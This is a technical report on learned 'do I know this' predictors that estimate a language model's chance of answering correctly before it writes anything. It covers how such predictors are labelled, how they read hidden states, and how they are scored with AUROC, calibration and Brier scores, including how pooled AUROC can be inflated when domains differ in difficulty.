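# How well learned "do I know this" predictors transfer across tasks and domains

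## What these predictors are and what it means for one to transfer

A "do I know this" predictor is a trained function that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct, before the model has written any of it. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it will respond to a question with something that looks like an answer whether or not it learned the fact in training. A predictor is meant to flag likely failures before anyone pays to generate the answer or relies on it.

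Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model, correctly gives 1809 as Charles Darwin's birth year, but it gives 1972 for the wrestler Yokozuna, who was born in 1966. Nothing in the second answer shows that it is wrong. A good predictor would return a number near 1 for Darwin and near 0 for Yokozuna after the model had read the question but before it had produced any of its answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), the source of both examples, trained a predictor on general trivia and then ran it on birth years. Darwin received one of the highest scores among the questions the model got right, and Yokozuna received one of the lowest among those it got wrong.

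### Predicting, judging and asking

Predicting from the question differs from judging a finished answer. In judging, the model first writes its answer, and then a classifier, or the model itself, estimates whether the answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this estimate P(True) and obtains it by showing the model its own proposed answer and asking whether it is true or false. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) describes a trained version, in which the question and answer go back into the model together and a classifier makes the estimate from the model's internal state over the pair.

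A judge also sees the answer, which helps in practice but makes it harder to learn what the model has stored. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that seeing the answer makes the task more like reading comprehension. Judging also happens too late to save the computation needed to write the answer. Saving that computation is one of the main reasons Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, make their estimate before the model generates its first token.

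This report covers only predictors that are trained on a record of a model's successes and failures and that never see an answer. One can also ask the model how confident it is. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked six open models for a figure between 0 and 100%, and on trivia the figures from several of the models separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. Some other methods are close to the predictors covered here. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to reply in steps of 10% to the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?", but saw no major gain in early experiments and dropped the idea. Chen and colleagues ask the model whether it is capable of answering and use the probability of "Yes", with no training and no generated text.

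### What the predictor reads

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. This list is the hidden state for that layer and token. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. The hidden state at the last token of a question can contain information from the whole question, as well as some information about the response the model will give.

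A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's hidden states as input while the model stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products, and a high total predicts that the model will answer correctly. In the simplest method, used in the Darwin example, the researcher averages the hidden states for the questions the model answered correctly, does the same for the questions it got wrong, and draws a line from the average for wrong answers to the average for correct ones. This line is the correctness direction, and a question's score is the position of its hidden state along the line.

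Kadavath and colleagues named the target quantity P(IK), for "probability that I know". If a model samples K answers to a question and c of them are correct, its P(IK) for that question is about c/K, and the predictor estimates this fraction in advance. A high P(IK) does not require knowledge in the ordinary sense. In an example they credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite number and names an integer between 1 and 100 at random, which will be correct about 75% of the time. A model may also succeed by reading the answer. Their predictor for a 52-billion-parameter model gave 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% once a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was in the prompt.

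Papers also differ in what they count as success. Chen and colleagues judge the single answer produced by choosing the most probable token at every step. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, average over up to 50 sampled answers in one experiment, and in others they count a question as solved if the most frequent of five answers is right. A question can be hard under one rule and easy under another, so predictors that use different rules have different targets even when the model and questions are the same.

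A hidden state mixes what Seo and colleagues call question-side and model-side information. Question-side information is what any reader could tell from the question, such as its topic, format or general difficulty. Model-side information is particular to one model, above all whether it has stored the fact. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can score well by recognising history questions and lowering its estimate for all of them, without detecting whether the model knows a particular date. A predictor can also use format, since random guessing gets half of all two-option questions right, and expect success whenever a question has two options. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their predictor might be learning how hard a question is in general. The usual control is a text-only baseline, a predictor trained on the same successes and failures that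 receives only the question's words or a separate model's numerical summary of them.

The two sides partly overlap. Fame is a question-side cue, because anyone can look up how famous a person is, but it also carries information about what a particular model has stored. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports a correlation of roughly 0.4 between the popularity of a question's subject and whether the largest GPT-3 model it tested answered correctly. The likely reason is that training text mentions famous subjects more often.

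### Scoring six predictions

The table shows six birth-year questions and Mistral 7B Instruct's real answers, both from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. The scores are invented for illustration, and the last column shows them halved.

| Person | Model's answer | True year | Outcome | Score | Halved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Darwin | 1809 | 1809 | right | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| Albert Einstein | 1879 | 1879 | right | 0.70 | 0.350 |
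| A. A. Milne | 1892 | 1882 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Jim Carter (actor) | 1948 | 1948 | right | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Yokozuna | 1972 | 1966 | wrong | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Victoria (German royal family) | "I don't know" | 1840 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.100 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen correctly answered question has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine pairs. Darwin and Einstein each outrank all three failures, while Carter outranks Yokozuna and Victoria but falls below Milne. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The correctness directions of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reach between 0.73 and 0.83 on held-out trivia questions, compared with between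 0.50 and 0.64 for the confidence the same models state in words.

A predictor is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the answers to questions that score about 0.7 should be right. We can check this by sorting the questions by score, dividing them into equal-sized groups (Kadavath and colleagues use ten), and comparing each group's average score with its share of right answers. Six questions are enough for only two groups. The top three scores average 0.67 and two of those answers are right, while the bottom three average 0.33 and one is right, so calibration is perfect on this crude test.

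The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. It is the mean squared gap between prediction and outcome,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for question i and cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Darwin contributes (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and Carter (0.45 − 1)² = 0.30, and the average over all six is 0.14.

Halving every score keeps the questions in the same order, so the same eight pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is still 0.89. But the scores are no longer calibrated. The top group now averages 0.33 although two thirds of its answers are right, and the bottom group averages 0.17 although one third are. The Brier score rises to 0.248, almost the 0.25 that a predictor would get here by giving every question 0.5. That constant predictor is perfectly calibrated on these six questions, because the model gets half of them right,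 but it can't distinguish the ones the model gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

Which failure matters depends on how the scores are used. Someone who can look up only half of the questions needs just the ranking, so the halved scores work as well as the originals. A rule such as "look it up if the score is below 0.5" needs calibrated scores. It selects the Carter, Yokozuna and Victoria questions for lookup with the original scores, but all six with the halved ones.

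Interpreting a Brier score also requires knowing the base rate, the share of questions in a domain that the model answers correctly. At a base rate of 10%, a predictor that assigns 0.1 to every question scores 0.09, which looks excellent even though the predictor doesn't separate the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate when all the questions come from one domain, but the domains' base rates do affect it when several domains are pooled.

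### What can change between training and use

A predictor transfers if, after training on one set of questions, it still works on another without further training. The answering model stays the same and only the questions change. The natural comparisons are chance and a predictor trained on the new questions, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues treat as an upper bound. As in the table, ranking and calibration can differ in quality. In the first P(IK) experiments, rankings on new tasks were partly useful but calibration was poor.

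The new questions may differ from the training questions in several ways. A new task changes what counts as success, as when a predictor trained on recalling names is applied to multi-step calculations or to writing programs that run. A new subject area keeps the task but changes the topic, as when a predictor trained on mixed trivia is given questions about which country the city of Hungerford is in. Rarer facts can lower the base rate of correct answers even when the task and topic stay the same, because the model has seen less about each subject. When questions have no answer, the label changes meaning, since the best response is to say that there is none. Longer output also makes the label harder to apply, because a page of biography can contain twenty true statements and three false ones, which a single label of "correct" doesn't describe.

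Six datasets recur in the experiments:

- TriviaQA, from *TriviaQA* (2017) by Joshi, Choi and colleagues, has 95,000 question-and-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts. It comes with evidence documents, which predictor experiments usually leave out.
- LAMBADA, from *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) by Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, asks for the last word of a story passage, which people can guess from the whole passage but not from its final sentence alone.
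- GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, has 8,500 word problems at the level of grade-school mathematics.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions in seven subjects, with difficulty tags from 1 to 5.
- LiveCodeBench, from *LiveCodeBench* (2024) by Jain, Han and colleagues, collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that researchers can test a model on problems newer than its training data, and grades programs by hidden tests.
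- PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, has 14,000 questions about people, places and works of widely varying fame, with Wikipedia page views as the measure of popularity.

### Two readings of a failed transfer

A predictor trained on trivia may fail on a task such as mathematics for one of two reasons. It may never have measured knowledge, and instead used topic cues to learn which kinds of trivia questions the model tends to get wrong. Those cues don't help with a math word problem. Or it may have picked up a real signal about the model's own state, but one specific to recalling facts. In that case, the hidden state may represent success at calculation differently, or not represent it until the model starts working on the problem.

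The results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues partly support each reading. Their trivia-trained direction reaches an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 on the cities and 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years, and for every model it does better there than a text-only baseline trained on the same trivia. Topic cues from trivia should not transfer that well. On GSM8K the direction reaches only 0.50 to 0.60, and they suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions. But they also trained a separate direction on each of their smaller datasets, and most of these were nearly perpendicular to one another. They take this as a sign that some of the directions had captured cues specific to one dataset.

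The two readings lead to different remedies. If the predictor has learned topic cues, training it on more trivia of the same kind will not help, and its good score on trivia overstated its ability. If the signal is real but local, a predictor trained on mathematics should find a corresponding signal there that cannot be inferred from the problem's wording alone. Probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on mathematics do reach an AUROC above 0.7 for several models, and they mostly outperform baselines that see only the text. Reading hidden states requires access to a model's internals, so both studies used open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. It is unknown whether larger proprietary systems behave the same way.

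## Building a predictor: labels, inputs and training

The training data for a predictor come from the answering model's own attempts. A researcher asks the model hundreds or thousands of questions, marks its answers, and stores each question with the result as its label. The predictor can only learn what these labels record, so how the researcher samples and marks the answers matters as much as the choice of classifier.

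### Thirty samples or one greedy answer

Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, the setting at which the model draws each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". Together the copies act as a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose that k of K answers are right and the predictor returns the probability p. Cross-entropy, the usual penalty for probability forecasts, charges −log p for each "know" copy and −log(1 − p) for each "don't know" copy, so the total is

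L(p) = −k log p − (K − k) log(1 − p).

This is lowest where k/p = (K − k)/(1 − p), which gives p = k/K. The best forecast for the example is 20/30, or 0.67, although no single copy has that label.

A label based on 30 samples is still somewhat noisy. If the model's true success rate on a question is 0.67, the share of right answers in 30 samples has a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33 / 30), or about 0.09. A question labeled 0.67 could easily be one that the model gets right 58% or 76% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues found that they needed unusually large training batches because of this noise. They used 7,680 copies at a time, the number that 256 questions produce at 30 copies each.

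The option that takes less compute is to generate one greedy answer, choosing the most probable token at every step, and mark it right or wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues label their questions this way. So do Chen and colleagues, who note that a greedy answer is quick to generate and the same every time, but accept that it may not reflect the model's best performance.

The two labels can disagree. Suppose a model gives the right name in 40% of its samples and spreads the rest over a dozen wrong names. The greedy answer will usually be the right name, so the greedy label is 1 while the soft label is 0.4. If the rest all give the same wrong name, the greedy label falls to 0 and the soft label stays at 0.4. The greedy label is the right target for a system that always answers greedily. If the system samples its answers, the soft label is closer to the target, because a single right-or-wrong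 mark depends partly on chance.

The greedy label takes less computation than sampling, since drawing thirty samples per question would multiply the computation needed to generate answers by thirty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues spent roughly 160 GPU-hours on their six models, most of it running the models over the questions, while fitting a predictor to 10,000 stored hidden states took under three minutes on an ordinary CPU.

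### How grading and lucky guesses distort the labels

Kadavath and colleagues graded TriviaQA answers by string comparison, and put ten worked examples in the prompt so that the model would nearly always answer in the expected format. String comparison marks a correct answer wrong if its wording is unexpected, so the question gets a "don't know" label even though the model knew the fact.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of error occurs. They took 100 answers by Qwen-3-8B, an open model, from each of three datasets, including SciQ, a set of science questions. They then compared automatic grades with those of a human who could search the web. The automatic graders were ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in wording between an answer and the reference; AlignScore, a trained model that scores whether two texts agree; and a language model.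 The table shows the share of matching grades, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly all the answers are wrong.

| Grader | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% (0.68) | 55% (0.23) | 95% (0.76) |
| AlignScore | 87% (0.73) | 60% (0.22) | 95% (0.76) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98% (0.96) | 94% (0.82) | 97% (0.88) |

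On SciQ, grading by word overlap was hardly better than chance. Chen and colleagues also use ROUGE-L on SciQ, but they accept answers at a score of 0.3, whereas Srey and colleagues required 0.5, so their error rate may differ. When Srey and colleagues trained probes on each grader's labels, those from the language model, Gemini, consistently gave the highest AUROC. Gemini was also their default grader for test answers, which may have favoured probes trained on its labels, but this is less of a concern because Gemini closely matched the human grader.

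Random grading errors mostly add noise. Systematic errors are worse because a predictor can learn them. For example, if the answer lists leave out alternative names, the predictor may learn to predict failure on questions whose answers have many names.

Lucky guesses, by contrast, raise labels. In Owain Evans's composite-number example, a model that picks at random from 1 to 100 would get about 22 of 30 samples right, so the question's soft label would be about 0.74, higher than that of many facts the model has partly learned. A greedy label would be worse, since it would most likely be 1. The label is correct as a forecast of success, and it misleads only someone who treats it as a measure of knowledge or wants the predictor to work on questions where guessing rarely works.

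One could correct for guessing by rescaling the success rate p to (p − g)/(1 − g), where g is the success rate of a random guess. The composite-number question would then score about 0. Kadavath and colleagues rescale some of their multiple-choice accuracies this way, but not their P(IK) labels. For most open questions, g is unknown. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, a model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Chen and colleagues had a language model check both the reasoning and the result on GSM8K, whereas Kadavath and colleagues checked only the final number.

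Labeling also requires a rule for refusals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which is reasonable for a predictor of success. Their average hidden state for wrong answers therefore includes questions the model declined to answer, so their predictor partly learns to predict refusals.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

Kadavath and colleagues added a value head to the model, a small extra output that returns one number at every token. They trained the head and the rest of the model together, applying the label only at the last token of the question. Their 52-billion-parameter predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out TriviaQA questions.

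Fine-tuning gives the predictor the most freedom, since the model can reorganise its hidden states to suit the new task. But it requires a second full-size network, because the fine-tuned copy is no longer the model whose answers supplied the labels. A good score after fine-tuning shows that a network of this size can learn to predict success, but the original model may not have represented its chances of success at all. A probe's score is easier to interpret because a probe can use only information that was already in the hidden state.

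### Logistic probes and the correctness direction

A logistic probe turns the hidden state h into a probability,

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and learns the weights w and the constant b by lowering the cross-entropy. It works with soft or hard labels and returns a probability directly. For Llama 3 8B it has 4,097 numbers to learn, and this is a weakness when labels are few. With fewer questions than weights, some choice of weights will nearly always reproduce the training labels perfectly, including the wrong ones. Srey and colleagues guard against this by tracking AUROC on validation questions, which take no part in the fitting, and stopping when it no longer improves.

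The correctness direction needs no such search. With μ_true and μ_false for the average hidden states of the questions answered correctly and wrongly, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues define

w = μ_true − μ_false, μ = ½(μ_true + μ_false), score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖.

The score is the signed distance of h from the midpoint μ, measured along the line between the averages. Suppose hidden states had only two entries. Two questions answered correctly gave (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two answered wrongly gave (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so w = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new question with the hidden state (4, 3) lies (1.5, 0) from the midpoint and scores (1.5 × 3 + 0 × 4)/5 = 0.9, on the "correct" side. A question with the hidden state (2, 1) scores (−0.5 × 3 − 2 × 4)/5 = −1.9, on the "wrong" side.

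These scores are not probabilities, but that doesn't affect the evaluation by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which uses only the ranking. To get probabilities, one can fit σ(a·score + c) on additional labelled questions, learning only the two numbers a and c.

The method ignores how widely the hidden states scatter around their averages. Suppose the averages stay the same, but the two entries vary independently within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first and 10 for the second. The first entry alone would separate the groups almost perfectly. But the correctness direction gives more weight to the second entry, because its averages lie further apart, and the direction's AUROC would be only about 0.67 if the scatter were normally distributed. A logistic probe with enough data would learn to rely on the first entry. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the simpler method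 to test whether a single direction separates success from failure, not to get the highest score.

The correctness direction needs few labels because averages settle quickly. It gave usable results with 160 TriviaQA questions, and with 2,560 it matched the performance from the full set of 48,540. Larger models needed fewer questions. Srey and colleagues similarly found that 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit for trained linear probes on Qwen-3-8B. A predictor therefore needs little labelling if it is used on the kind of question it was trained on. But on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic reasoning, the trivia direction stayed near chance however many trivia questions it learned from.

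### A score that needs no training

Chen and colleagues need no labels, because they use the probability that the model would reply "Yes" when asked whether it can answer. A language model's output layer converts a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Keeping only the scores z for "Yes" and "No" gives

P(Yes) = e^z(Yes) / (e^z(Yes) + e^z(No)).

A model normally applies its output layer only to the last layer's hidden state. Chen and colleagues apply it at every layer and at the last several tokens, then take a weighted average of the results, which they call Internal Confidence. The weights fall off as exp(−α d²), where d is the distance in layers or tokens from a chosen centre. By default, the centre is the last token at the last layer, and α = 1. With these defaults, the last layer receives about 72% of the weight, the layer before it 27%, and the rest almost none.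 The same proportions apply to the tokens.

On TriviaQA, Internal Confidence has an AUROC of 0.65 for Phi-3.8B, 0.69 for Llama-8B and 0.72 for Qwen-14B. On GSM8K it has 0.54, 0.66 and 0.67. Computing the score takes 0.3 seconds per GSM8K question with Qwen-14B, while the methods that first generate an answer take between 10 and 181 seconds. Most of these methods do no better on GSM8K, but the best of them reaches an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA.

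Chen and colleagues did not compare Internal Confidence with a trained probe, so the value of the labels is hard to judge. The correctness direction reaches 0.80 on TriviaQA for Llama 3.1 8B, but Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the base model, while Chen and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version and marked answers differently. The gap between the two methods still suggests that labels help on familiar questions. Labels are also needed for calibration. With Qwen-14B on TriviaQA, Internal Confidence differs from the observed success rate by about 27 percentage points on average, and a user can't detect or correct such an error without marked answers.

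### Choosing the layer and the token

A probe reads the hidden state at one layer and one token. The last token of the prompt is the natural choice because it is the only prompt position where the model has read the whole question. The best layer is less obvious, so the standard approach is to train a separate probe for each combination of layer and token, compare them on validation questions, and keep the best. With 32 layers and 5 positions, this means 160 probes. The selected probe will look somewhat better on the validation questions than it really is, so its final score has to come from questions that weren't used to select it.

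Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fixed the position at the question's last token and set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the layer. They tried every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones, training on two thirds of the questions and testing on the other third, in rotation. Performance was poor in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. They used that layer for every other dataset, and list this reliance on one dataset as a limitation.

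The best layer for trivia may be a poor one for other tasks. Chen and colleagues found signs of this when they looked for the layer and token at which P(Yes) best separates the questions a model can answer from those it can't. The best point tends to be near the last layer and the last token for TriviaQA and SciQ, but in lower layers for GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was at layer 9 in Phi-3.8B and layer 7 in Llama-8B. P(Yes) from the last layer did worse than chance on that dataset, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43. Internal Confidence reached AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.63 when Chen and colleagues centred it on the layers they had found with 100 validation questions.

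This evidence applies only indirectly to trained probes. The output layer is built to read the last layer, so P(Yes) may fail at a middle layer where a trained probe would succeed. Still, a trivia predictor may fail on mathematics because it reads the wrong layer, even if a useful signal exists elsewhere in the network. Choosing the layer on several unrelated datasets would reduce this risk. Choosing it on the new domain would reduce the risk further, but that requires labelled answers from the domain, so the result would no longer show how well the predictor transfers without them. Giving the probe all layers at once may not solve the problem, since in the tests by Srey and colleagues it gave an average AUROC of 0.81, against 0.82 for the last layer alone.

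### Comparing probe designs under the same conditions

Most studies change the labels, the model and the probe together, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Srey and colleagues varied one condition at a time and held the others fixed. They compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets with five open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, using about 1,000 questions per dataset and a linear probe by default. The datasets cover short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Their probes read the model's state while it writes the answer, so in this report's terms they are judges of finished answers. The results can therefore guide the design of question-only predictors but don't test them directly.

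The inputs in the table differ greatly in size. The last hidden state has thousands of entries. The lookback ratio measures how much each attention head (a component that draws information from earlier tokens) attends to the prompt rather than the answer so far. Internal Variance has only three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and the third measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The layer determinant is one of those three numbers used alone. All values are AUROCs. The first column averages over all five models, and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B only.

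| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hidden states averaged over layers and tokens | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Layer determinant | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Raw hidden states and attention patterns are among the best inputs on the dataset that supplied the training questions, and they still do well on another dataset of the same format. Most of their advantage disappears when the format changes. A researcher who chose a design by its score on questions like those in training would pick the lookback ratio over Internal Variance, and the resulting predictor would do 0.20 worse on a new format.

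Srey and colleagues conclude that structured and compressed inputs are more robust. For Qwen-3-8B, this conclusion rests mainly on Internal Variance. The ten highest token probabilities are also compact, but they do slightly worse than the raw hidden state on a new format. Srey and colleagues warn against concluding that the layer determinant works better outside its training dataset, although its scores appear to show this. With one number as input, the probe mostly learns whether a high value predicts success or failure. It can get this wrong on the training dataset, and probes trained on different datasets sometimes rank the same test questions in nearly opposite orders. With Gemma-3-12B, the compact inputs again tended to lose less performance, but their ranking changed considerably and no single input was best throughout.

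*Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) also describes probes on hidden states as effective but hard to transfer, and replaces them with a compact score of how much a model's layers agree. On familiar data, across three models, the score is on average within 1.8 percentage points of a probe's AUPRC, a ranking measure that focuses on one of the two classes. Compression may therefore reduce performance on familiar questions less than the drop from 0.82 to 0.76 for Internal Variance suggests.

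Srey and colleagues tried replacing the linear probe with more powerful classifiers, two kinds of small neural network. These generally made transfer worse, probably because they learned more of the patterns peculiar to one dataset. They improved predictions from weak inputs on familiar data, but added little when the inputs were hidden states.

The prompt also affected how well probes worked. On two multiple-choice datasets, Srey and colleagues asked the model for the answer alone, for one sentence of reasoning first, or for step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning did not lower the model's accuracy, but probes generally did worst with the single sentence, and step-by-step reasoning restored only part of the loss. There were exceptions, such as competition mathematics, where reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probe's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Part of the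 effect must come from the extra text, which a question-only predictor does not use. But the instruction to reason is already in the prompt when such a predictor reads the hidden state, and it changes which questions the model gets right. A predictor trained under one instruction therefore needs to be retested before it is used under another.

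## Scoring a predictor on several domains at once

A transfer test usually covers several domains, and the simplest way to summarise it is to pool all the questions and compute one AUROC. This pooled AUROC can be high even if the predictor is no better than chance within each domain, as long as it gives lower scores to questions from domains where the model is less accurate.

### A predictor that uses only the topic

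Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 trivia questions and 20 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly, and a predictor uses only a question's domain. It returns the base rate for that domain, 0.8 for every trivia question and 0.2 for every arithmetic question.

The model gave 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, which makes 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In the table, a pair earns one point if the predictor gives the right answer the higher score, and half a point if the two scores are tied.

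| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Order of scores | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Trivia | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | tied | 800 |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | tied | 800 |
| Trivia | Arithmetic | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | correct | 6,400 |
| Arithmetic | Trivia | 20 × 20 = 400 | reversed | 0 |

The points add up to 8,000 out of 10,000, so the pooled AUROC is 0.80. Within trivia and within arithmetic, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC for each is 0.50. The pooled AUROC is as high as those of the correctness directions on held-out trivia, so someone who saw only the pooled figure could easily think this predictor was just as good.

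The problem doesn't show up in the other usual scores either. The predictor is perfectly calibrated in both domains, and its Brier score is 0.16, well below the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get.

The pooled AUROC depends on how far apart the groups' base rates are. If two equally large groups have base rates of a and 1 − a, with a above one half, a predictor that gives every item its group's base rate has a pooled AUROC of exactly a. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with an agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The agent fixed one problem in the Django web framework in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. Giving every run its task's failure rate predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.90 across both tasks pooled,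 but 0.50 within each task.

A predictor can also get such a score by accident. One trained on trivia might give low scores to anything that doesn't look like trivia. If it gives all the arithmetic questions the same low score and all the trivia questions the same high one, its pooled AUROC is again 0.80. If a stronger model gets 95 of the arithmetic questions right and still 80 of the trivia questions, the same scores give a pooled AUROC of 0.33, which is worse than chance. With both models, the predictor performs at chance within each domain.

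### Pairs within a group and pairs between groups

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

pooled = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between.

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. "Within" is the AUROC over those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC over the pairs that combine two groups. The formula holds because AUROC is itself an average over pairs, and every pair is of one kind or the other. If group g has R_g right answers and W_g wrong ones, then

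λ = Σ R_g W_g / (Σ R_g · Σ W_g).

In the example, 3,200 of the 10,000 pairs have both members in the same domain, so λ = 0.32. All of them are ties, so the within term is 0.50. Of the other 6,800 pairs, 6,400 are in the right order, so the between term is 6,400/6,800 = 0.941. The formula gives 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.941 = 0.80, as before.

The weight on the within term, λ, shrinks as the number of groups grows. With K groups of equal size and equal base rate, λ is 1/K, so in a test on ten such domains, 90% of the pairs combine two different domains. Differences in base rate lower λ further, from 0.50 to 0.32 in the example.

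A pooled AUROC can also be too low. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that is perfect within every group but orders the groups arbitrarily. With four equally large groups and a base rate of one half in each, λ is 0.25, the within term is 1 and the between term is 0.5, so the pooled AUROC is 0.625. A trivia-trained predictor could have this problem if its signal carried over to new domains but its scores were all shifted up in one domain and down in another, so a low pooled AUROC doesn't prove that transfer failed.

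### Within a domain or within a question

The groups in the formula can be domains, or single questions if the model has attempted each question several times. The choice matters a great deal for question-only predictors. They give every attempt at a question the same score, so all pairs within a question are ties and the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. This is not a fault, since a predictor can't distinguish right attempts from wrong ones without access to the answers. The fair test is whether it can rank different questions from the same domain.

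The within-question test is the right one for a monitor that reads an answer while the model is writing it. Most of the 2026 evidence on pooled AUROC concerns such monitors, or scores computed from finished answers. AUROC is computed from pairs in the same way for question-only predictors, but the size of the pooling effect may differ.

Bulut took 192,315 solutions to mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and scored each one by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This score uses neither the wording of the problem nor the solution, and its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers report for probes on the model's internal state.

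He then rebuilt one of those probes on public data, with 256 attempts by a smaller model at each of 128 problems. The probe used the hidden states at the first four tokens of the solution and had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. A later check, which he had not planned, did find a signal about individual attempts, but it was small on average and mostly confined to three problems that the model rarely failed.

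Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same pattern in agents. Their largest collection has 80,036 runs by three models on 3,591 programming tasks. Their reference, a "difficulty oracle", scored each run by how often the same model had failed the same task. It reached 0.945 pooled and 0.500 within a task. A predictor that read the first five turns of the run reached 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within a task. On two other collections, more than 99.93% of the pairs combined runs from different tasks, so performance within a task had almost no effect on the pooled figure.

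In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues scored finished answers to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions by how sharply the model favoured its chosen tokens. AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and on average 99.05% of these pairs contained answers to different questions. The best-performing score had an AUROC of 0.799 over all pairs, 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.583 on pairs from the same question.

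These results count against monitors more than against question-only predictors. A probe that detects a problem's difficulty before the model starts is working as a question-only predictor, even if its designers wanted something else. The results do show how high a pooled score difficulty alone can produce, but the oracle is an upper reference because it uses the outcomes of other attempts at the same task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used only the task's text and the software project's name, the pooled AUROC was about 0.60 on one collection and 0.62 on another.

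Coarse labels can be much more predictive than that. On a benchmark with tasks from ten domains, the same researchers got a pooled AUROC of 0.826 using only each task's domain and the difficulty tier assigned by the benchmark's designers. Predictors that used the early part of the run scored between 0.73 and 0.75. This is the closest real case to the trivia and arithmetic example, although the tiers contain more information than a topic does.

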